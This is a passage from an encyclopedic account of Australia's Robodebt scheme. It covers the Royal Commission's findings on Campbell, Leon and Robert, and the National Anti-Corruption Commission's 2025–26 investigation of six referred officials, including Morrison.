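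**The PwC report.** On 31 January 2017 Campbell contacted a partner at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which DHS then engaged to review the scheme's processes. Shane West, another partner, told the Commission that PwC had found many flaws and had drafted a detailed report of about 70 pages. PwC never delivered the report. InDaily's *Robodebt auditors PwC to appear before royal commission* (2023) says the department told the consultants that a visual presentation would be enough. DHS still paid PwC $853,859, which the firm promised to repay after the Commission drew attention to the payment, according to Crikey.

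PwC's staff had understood throughout the engagement that they were contracted to deliver the report. Holmes found that Campbell decided they should not finish it, and inferred that she thought its account of the scheme's deficiencies would damage the department's reputation and her own. The sealed chapter attributed a further motive to her, to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. Concern for reputation is a better explanation, because the Ombudsman had published his report in April and PwC's work did not stop until June. There is also little written evidence of an instruction to stop. In 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission required PwC to produce any record of such an instruction, but none of the eight documents it received contained one.

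Campbell received another warning in July 2017, when the barrister Peter Hanks KC criticised the scheme's legality at an administrative law conference. Musolino emailed Campbell a summary that evening. Campbell's lawyers submitted that she had not actively chosen to do nothing, because the department's lawyers had not proposed any action. Holmes rejected this and criticised Campbell's apparent lack of interest in the arguments. DHS resumed averaging in August. Campbell may have sincerely believed that the scheme was legal while ignoring evidence that it wasn't, but by then she had very little basis for that belief.

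### Leon and the Solicitor-General's opinion

Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell at DHS, had not helped create the scheme. The Commission thought it reasonable for her, early in her tenure, to rely on Musolino's assurances in 2018 that the scheme was lawful. In August that year, DSS obtained draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, but the official responsible never had it finalised or passed to Campbell, who was by then DSS secretary.

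In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Leon agreed on 7 March to seek comprehensive advice on the case from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal practice. The next day she wrote to the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, objecting to a section on legality in his draft follow-up report on Robodebt. She cited the court case and told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section.

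The Commission's harshest criticism of Leon concerns this letter. The Commission found that she had no proper basis for her statement and already had enough information to doubt it. It concluded that she wanted to avoid public and political scrutiny and was not genuinely concerned about prejudicing the court. The draft advice arrived on 27 March and said that Masterton had good prospects. Two days later Manthorpe sent Leon an embargoed copy of his final report, which omitted the section on legality, and she did not correct what she had told him.

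InQueensland (2023) reported that the finding about avoiding scrutiny concerned Leon's handling of the Masterton litigation. The finding in the Attorney-General's Department's summary is narrower and concerns her request to Manthorpe. The Commonwealth did try to prevent the court from ruling on averaging, but the Commission did not attribute bad faith to Leon, who was following her officials' advice.

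The draft advice recommended consulting senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole. DHS took five months to deliver the brief, and Holmes held Leon responsible for ensuring that it was done urgently. The opinion reached Leon on 24 September. She told Robert, the responsible minister, on 29 October, and DSS did not receive it until 7 November, although government rules required her agency to share it. In the meantime, another barrister had advised that the Commonwealth had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. Holmes did not think Leon was acting in bad faith, and suggested that her hesitation might reflect a long-standing reluctance in both departments to pass on bad news.

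### Robert and cabinet solidarity

Robert and his officials disagreed about when he first learned of the legal problem. Tim Ffrench, a senior DHS lawyer, testified that he took the draft advice to a meeting with Robert on 4 July 2019, explained its difficulties, and said that the department was seeking the Solicitor-General's opinion. Robert said it would have been extraordinary for officials to leave such important advice out of a written brief. Holmes agreed that the omission was remarkable, but accepted that officials had told Robert about the advice orally. Ffrench kept no record of the meeting, but Leon had already written on a draft brief that the minister would "also need to be briefed orally". She explained that this was to limit how many people saw the advice.

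After that meeting Robert continued to defend the scheme in public. He told an interviewer on 31 July that in 80% of cases recipients could not explain their income, and that a review had confirmed the debt in 99.2% of those. On 17 September he explained the 99.2% figure differently, saying that only 0.8% of the decisions had been overturned on appeal.

The Commission checked these claims against figures from Services Australia, formerly DHS. The agency had raised debts in about 55% of the cases in which it asked people to explain a discrepancy. The error rate could be as low as 0.8% only if it counted debts changed by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and left out the roughly 16% that staff had revised internally. Using that figure also meant assuming that anyone who did not seek a review owed the money. Holmes found the July statement untrue and the September one "at best, misleading".

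Robert testified that he had held a "strong personal view" that averaging produced incorrect debts, but had defended the scheme because cabinet solidarity required it. Under this convention, ministers must publicly support cabinet's decisions even if they argued against them in private. Holmes accepted that the convention obliged him to support the government's policy. But a minister can do that without saying how many of the policy's debts are accurate, and she held that nothing compels ministers to make factual statements they know to be false or have good reason to suspect are untrue.

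Robert's defence also damaged him. By telling the Commission that he had privately thought averaging was wrong, he made it much harder to argue that he had no reason to doubt a claim of near-perfect accuracy and had made an honest mistake in trusting his department.

### Who ended Robodebt

Leon said that when she told Robert about the Solicitor-General's opinion on 29 October, he replied, "Legal advice is just advice." Robert did not recall the conversation. Holmes thought his memory was mistaken but did not consider the remark significant. Ffrench remembered Robert saying something similar, possibly in July, that advice was only an opinion until a court declared the law.

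Their accounts of a meeting on 8 November conflicted more seriously. Robert said he had formally instructed Leon to stop using averaged tax data as the sole or partial basis for debts. Leon said she had advised him to apologise to recipients and admit the error, and that he answered, "We absolutely will not be doing that, we will double down." She said he wanted to find other data to keep identifying debts.

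A diary note of the meeting counted in Robert's favour because it recorded the instruction and his intention to put it in writing. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 40* (2023) page lists the exhibits for his evidence on 2 March, which also include a note by Leon, ministerial submissions from that November and a letter to the DHS secretary with a file name dated 12 November.

Holmes found that the weight of the evidence was strongly against Robert having given the instruction on 7 or 8 November. She thought the meeting had only discussed options, and that Robert probably still hoped to save parts of the scheme. The government also had a reason to delay a clear order, because it wanted to announce the end of averaging in the most palatable terms and an instruction to staff might have leaked first. She concluded that Leon, not Robert, was the first to take steps to end Robodebt.

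Holmes found that Robert probably did say "double down", as Leon testified, but meant that the government would look for other ways to recover debts and would not admit error. She did not accept the most damaging reading of Leon's evidence, that he was rejecting the Solicitor-General's opinion. On 12 November, before a meeting of the Expenditure Review Committee, Robert asked Porter, by then Attorney-General, whether he agreed with the opinion, and Porter said he did. A week later Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, and it closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

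## How the findings were contested and re-examined, 2023 to 2026

Holmes left a sealed chapter out of the public version of her July 2023 report. In it she referred named people to other bodies, and she directed that nobody publish the chapter or identify them. On 6 July she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates serious corruption in the federal public sector. They were Morrison, Campbell, Withnell, Wilson, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, a DSS manager who reported to Wilson. The chapter has since become public, and the March 2026 report on the corruption investigation sets out its findings about all six.

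To refer someone, Holmes only had to consider that the evidence might raise a corruption issue. In most cases she went further. She wrote, for example, that Campbell was "knowingly involved" in misleading cabinet. She was more careful about Morrison, writing that the evidence raised the question of whether he had known the New Policy Proposal was misleading, or had dishonestly avoided asking.

### The public service inquiry

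A separate inquiry into public servants' conduct finished first. In September 2024 it found 97 breaches of the public service Code of Conduct by 12 people, including Campbell and Leon.

According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Operation of the taskforce*, independent reviewers decided each allegation on the balance of probabilities, applying the Briginshaw standard. They relied mainly on evidence already before the Royal Commission and interviewed some witnesses again. They judged behaviour objectively, so an official's genuine belief that they had acted properly was no defence. Intent was generally relevant only to the penalty. One unnamed official had knowingly included false statements in a document for senior officers, but the reviewers did not need proof of such knowledge to find a breach.

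Campbell's evidence that she had believed Robodebt was legal therefore helped her little in this inquiry, although it mattered a great deal in the corruption investigation. The inquiry's 2024 findings don't establish that she or Leon was dishonest, and the later finding that Campbell was not corrupt doesn't overturn them.

### From no action to an investigation

On 16 April 2024 a deputy commissioner decided that the National Anti-Corruption Commission would take no action on any of the six referrals. After complaints, the Commission's Inspector examined how it had made the decision. The Commission's head had declared a conflict of interest concerning one of the six people. The Inspector criticised the process, not the strength of the allegations, and found that mistakes in managing this conflict amounted to "officer misconduct".

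On the Inspector's recommendation, the agency asked Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, to reconsider the six referrals independently. In February 2025 he decided that all six warranted investigation. He reasoned that an investigation might produce enough evidence for a prosecution, and that if it didn't, the public might still have an interest in knowing the result.

Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner who had not taken part in the original decision, began the investigation on 4 April 2025. Nettle became her chief adviser and helped with the hearings and the report. Between August and October, 39 witnesses, including all six people who had been referred, gave evidence over 35 days of private hearings.

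Kilgour had to decide whether anyone had engaged in corrupt conduct, which includes an official's dishonest performance of their duties and breaches of public trust. She also applied the balance of probabilities and the Briginshaw standard, so a higher standard of proof does not explain why her conclusions differed from Holmes's. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published these results:

| Person | Main allegation in the sealed chapter | Result |
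|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Did nothing to ensure that cabinet was properly informed in 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading DSS |
| Serena Wilson | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
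| Kathryn Campbell | Helped mislead cabinet in 2015; halted legal advice and the PwC report in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Allowed cabinet to be misled in 2015, possibly dishonestly | No corrupt conduct |

### What DSS told the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation into Robodebt in January 2017. Wilson and Halbert, who both knew about the 2014 advice, met his staff on 16 January. The day before, DHS had told Wilson and Halbert that it averaged income "as a last resort" when people did not respond, and that this was no different in principle from its old practice. Wilson asked DSS lawyers whether that was lawful, and on 24 January they advised that it was. Holmes found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on its author had influenced it.

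Neither Wilson nor Halbert mentioned the 2014 advice or any legal doubts at the meeting. Holmes considered their silence misleading because they knew the Ombudsman would examine legality. Kilgour disagreed because the meeting was about the scope of the investigation, and she saw no reason for the Ombudsman's staff to expect legal advice there. Her view seems right, particularly as both officials were still waiting for their lawyers' answer.

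On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice DSS had received about averaging income to calculate overpayments. Two officials thought the request covered only averaging as a last resort, but DSS lawyers persuaded them to include the 2014 advice. A draft reply at 11 am on 23 February referred to both the 2014 advice and the favourable 2017 advice, but the reply DSS sent at 4.21 pm included only the 2017 advice.

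No witness remembered removing the 2014 advice. Emails showed that Halbert's assistant had sent Wilson only the 2017 advice at 3.35 pm, and that Wilson had replied "Fine to go" at 4.10 pm. Wilson told the Royal Commission that she could not recall removing the 2014 advice. She initially told Kilgour the same, but after seeing the emails she conceded that she had probably removed it or told someone else to. She continued to deny meaning to mislead anyone.

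The Ombudsman's office then asked specifically for the advice about legislative change. DSS supplied it on 1 March and said that DHS had adjusted its plan in response to DSS's concerns, that DSS had therefore stopped asking for legislation, and that the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. This was misleading because DHS had kept the part DSS had objected to: automatically averaging the income of people who did not respond.

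Halbert had suggested the claim about adjustments. An earlier draft said it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the plan or DHS had changed it. She wrote that she thought "two things happened": DHS adjusted the process, and DSS came to understand it better. Holmes found that she knew this was false. But Halbert had not been involved when DSS changed its position in March 2015, and she had nothing of her own to cover up. She told Kilgour that she had tried to find out what happened, but that Wilson seemed not to remember and another manager in effect refused to help. She had an email from a colleague, Murray Kimber, recalling a "revised proposal", and probably also 2015 emails in which DSS officials gradually stopped insisting on legislation. Kilgour thought Halbert could honestly have reached the wrong conclusion from this material.

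Wilson knew more, and she had nearly three hours to consider the explanation to the Ombudsman before approving it. The explanation was that DSS had come to understand how a process that included averaging complied with the law. But Wilson told both inquiries that she had stopped asking for legislation in 2015 because Golightly had assured her that DHS would not use averaging. If that was true, she had good reason to know that the explanation was false. Kilgour accepted Wilson's account of what she had believed in March 2015, and it became part of the case against her.

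The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson feared being blamed for letting DSS approve an unlawful scheme. In late 2015, Kimber asked her whether DSS should warn the minister that legislation might be necessary, and she answered that the government wanted to go ahead. Kilgour also argued that if Wilson had first learned about averaging on 15 January 2017, she would have been outraged and reported it to her secretary. This argument is weaker because, as Wilson's lawyers pointed out, she immediately asked for legal advice, which someone starting a cover-up would be unlikely to do. But her evidence still conflicts with the explanation of 1 March, regardless of when she learned about averaging.

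Kilgour rejected Holmes's further finding that DSS had deliberately withheld the instructions given to its lawyers in 2014. She thought Wilson had probably not considered them relevant, and a DSS lawyer helping with the reply had not suggested including them either. Despite DSS's misleading answers, the Ombudsman's staff concluded in an appendix to their draft report of 10 March 2017 that legislation did not authorise averaging. The Ombudsman's office removed the appendix before publication, for reasons that remain unexplained, so it is uncertain how much those answers affected the outcome. Wilson's lawyers argued that her conduct could not be corrupt because it had not made the Ombudsman act dishonestly. Kilgour held that Wilson's dishonesty in performing her own duties was enough.

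### Musolino's legal advice

Holmes made two allegations of dishonesty against Musolino. The first was that in 2017 she did not tell DHS executives that averaging was unlawful, because she expected them not to want that advice. The second was that in 2018, when advising Leon, she exaggerated the legal case for averaging to avoid exposing her earlier failure, and relied on a legal principle she knew did not exist.

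Musolino had told the Royal Commission that she assigned another lawyer to review the internal advice of January 2017, but Holmes did not accept that evidence. She told Kilgour that when she returned from leave on 16 January, her first reaction was to find out what legal advice DHS already had. Emails show that on 21 January she told Golightly and another deputy secretary, Jonathan Hutson, that she did not think DHS had any advice on the whole process, and that it could consider getting some. Two days later she sent Hutson questions for an external review and recommended one if the department wanted assurance about the law. Golightly, who had written that she was unsure whether she wanted to "scare the horses", decided against the review.

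Musolino's proposal that outside lawyers examine the legal problem makes it harder to believe that she wanted to hide it. But she could recommend a review without telling the executives about the doubts her own staff had raised. The emails also contain nothing about her advice to Leon a year later. On that advice, Holmes had alleged that Musolino knew the principle was false, so showing that she had the law wrong was not enough to prove the allegation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Musolino had not engaged in corrupt conduct in either year.

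### Withnell and the meeting of 27 February 2015

Withnell told the Royal Commission that DHS had abandoned averaging before the proposal went to cabinet. But he told Kilgour that DHS had kept it as a last resort, after a full manual investigation. His lawyers then submitted that there was too little evidence to establish what he had told DSS. But he had admitted telling Kimber and another DSS manager, Paul McBride, more than once on 27 February 2015 that there would be no averaging.

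Kilgour found that he knew this was false and called his evidence on it a deliberate lie. If his account were true, DHS would have asked cabinet to approve recovering more than $1 billion without deciding or costing how to do it. In July 2015 he had also edited a draft brief on the pilot which stated that DHS raised debts from tax data when people did not respond.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had deliberately misled DSS. It did not find that he meant to mislead cabinet, because his colleagues might have persuaded him by then that legislation was unnecessary. Kimber and McBride were not misled for long, since they and their staff continued to warn in March that the proposal might need legislation. Kilgour still considered the attempt corrupt. She accepted that Withnell was exhausted and that Golightly bullied her staff, and wrote that this might reduce his culpability,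 but that an order from Golightly would not have excused him.

### Where the reasoning on Campbell differed

Kilgour agreed with most of Holmes's facts on whether Campbell had misled cabinet but drew a different inference from them. Holmes had thought it implausible that someone so experienced could overlook the changes to the proposal. Kilgour pointed out that Finn Pratt, the secretary of DSS, had missed the problem too. Pratt's department was responsible for the proposal's legality, and nobody suggested that he had meant to mislead cabinet. Campbell also knew that DSS had to decide whether legislation was necessary, and could assume that it had done so.

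Kilgour saw no plausible motive either. She thought it very unlikely that Campbell would risk prosecution and her career to please a minister from another department, especially as someone would probably soon discover that the scheme was unlawful. But the government kept raising debts this way for more than four years. The comparison with Pratt is more convincing, although it shows only that a secretary could miss the changes, not that Campbell did. Kilgour initially described an innocent oversight as a reasonable possibility. Her final conclusion, that Campbell did not intentionally mislead cabinet, goes further and depends heavily on the lack of motive.

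Kilgour had more testimony from the lawyers involved in the halted legal advice. Several said nobody had told them to stop. Emails, many of them already Royal Commission exhibits, showed they had continued drafting for three days after Campbell returned on 10 January 2017. Holmes had inferred an instruction to stop from an email in which the acting chief lawyer, Lisa Carmody, wrote that circumstances had "moved beyond this". Carmody said she had been referring to the Ombudsman's investigation, which had become the priority. On 20 January Campbell wrote that DHS had to make sure the scheme was "in accordance with the law". The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Golightly's decision not to seek external advice was the most likely reason the work ended.

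In new evidence about the PwC report, Jason McNamara, who managed the project at DHS, testified that the presentation to Tudge was as critical as the draft report. He thought DHS had probably not wanted the report because someone might leak it, whereas the presentation was attached to a cabinet submission and easier to keep confidential. Kilgour accepted this explanation, which is close to Holmes's view that Campbell wanted to protect the department's reputation. But Kilgour found that Golightly had probably given the instruction without Campbell's involvement.

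Her reasons were that Golightly managed the contract, had tried to influence the review, and was more worried about criticism. Campbell had also denied involvement under oath. This is a reasonable case, but no witness or document directly identified Golightly as the source of the instruction, and Golightly could not answer the finding.

### Where the reasoning on Morrison differed

Holmes and Kilgour asked different legal questions about Morrison. Holmes asked whether he had met his ministerial responsibility to ensure that cabinet was properly informed, while Kilgour asked whether he had acted dishonestly or in bad faith. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister must answer for the department's mistakes even when not personally at fault. Morrison could therefore have failed in that responsibility without being corrupt.

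But Kilgour also disagreed with Holmes that Morrison should have realised the New Policy Proposal was misleading. Morrison testified that he saw no relevant inconsistency between the proposal and the Executive Minute. He regarded the minute as permission to develop an idea and the proposal as the departments' final advice. He said the Expenditure Review Committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, worked from Department of Finance summaries, and usually paid little attention to the proposals attached to them. Kilgour accepted that ministers had to rely on this process.

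Nobody contradicted this account of the committee, though much of it came from Morrison himself. The account explains why ministers did not usually check their departments' legal advice, but it is a weaker answer to Holmes's point that Morrison had signed a specific warning about this proposal a month earlier.

Holmes and Kilgour also disagreed about what would have happened if Morrison had asked why the advice had changed. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had dropped averaging. Kilgour thought Pratt would have consulted Wilson, who would have consulted Kimber, and the answer would have been that DSS now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. She thought Morrison could reasonably have accepted this. Both answers are guesses, and the one Kilgour imagined closely resembles part of the explanation that DSS gave the Ombudsman in 2017, which she found misleading.

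The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not decide what officials had told Morrison about DHS's older use of averaging, so it neither upheld nor overturned Holmes's finding that his evidence on this point was untrue.

### Private hearings and no prosecutions

The National Anti-Corruption Commission must by law hold hearings in private unless exceptional circumstances justify a public hearing and holding one is in the public interest. Kilgour did not consider referrals from a royal commission exceptional. She was also concerned that public hearings could prejudice a later trial, harm witnesses unfairly, and reinforce mistaken public commentary before she had established the facts.

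The risk to a trial was a good reason for privacy while prosecution remained possible. The concern about reputations was a weaker reason, because all six had already faced public questioning at the Royal Commission. Privacy also makes the findings harder to assess, because Kilgour relied partly on how Withnell and Wilson behaved while giving evidence. The public could not watch them testify, and readers of her report have only extracts from their testimony.

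Kilgour did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not use what the two had told her investigation, including Wilson's concession about removing the 2014 advice and Withnell's evidence that he had always known the plan involved averaging. Kilgour wrote that their Royal Commission testimony would be admissible, although section 6DD of the Royal Commissions Act generally prevents such use. If she was wrong, the criminal case was even weaker.

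Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how the departments had run and defended Robodebt, but wrote that even serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. She made no new recommendations. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had told her in February 2026 that the government had implemented Holmes's recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

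In July 2026 a Services Australia employee alleged mistreatment over her part in the Royal Commission.
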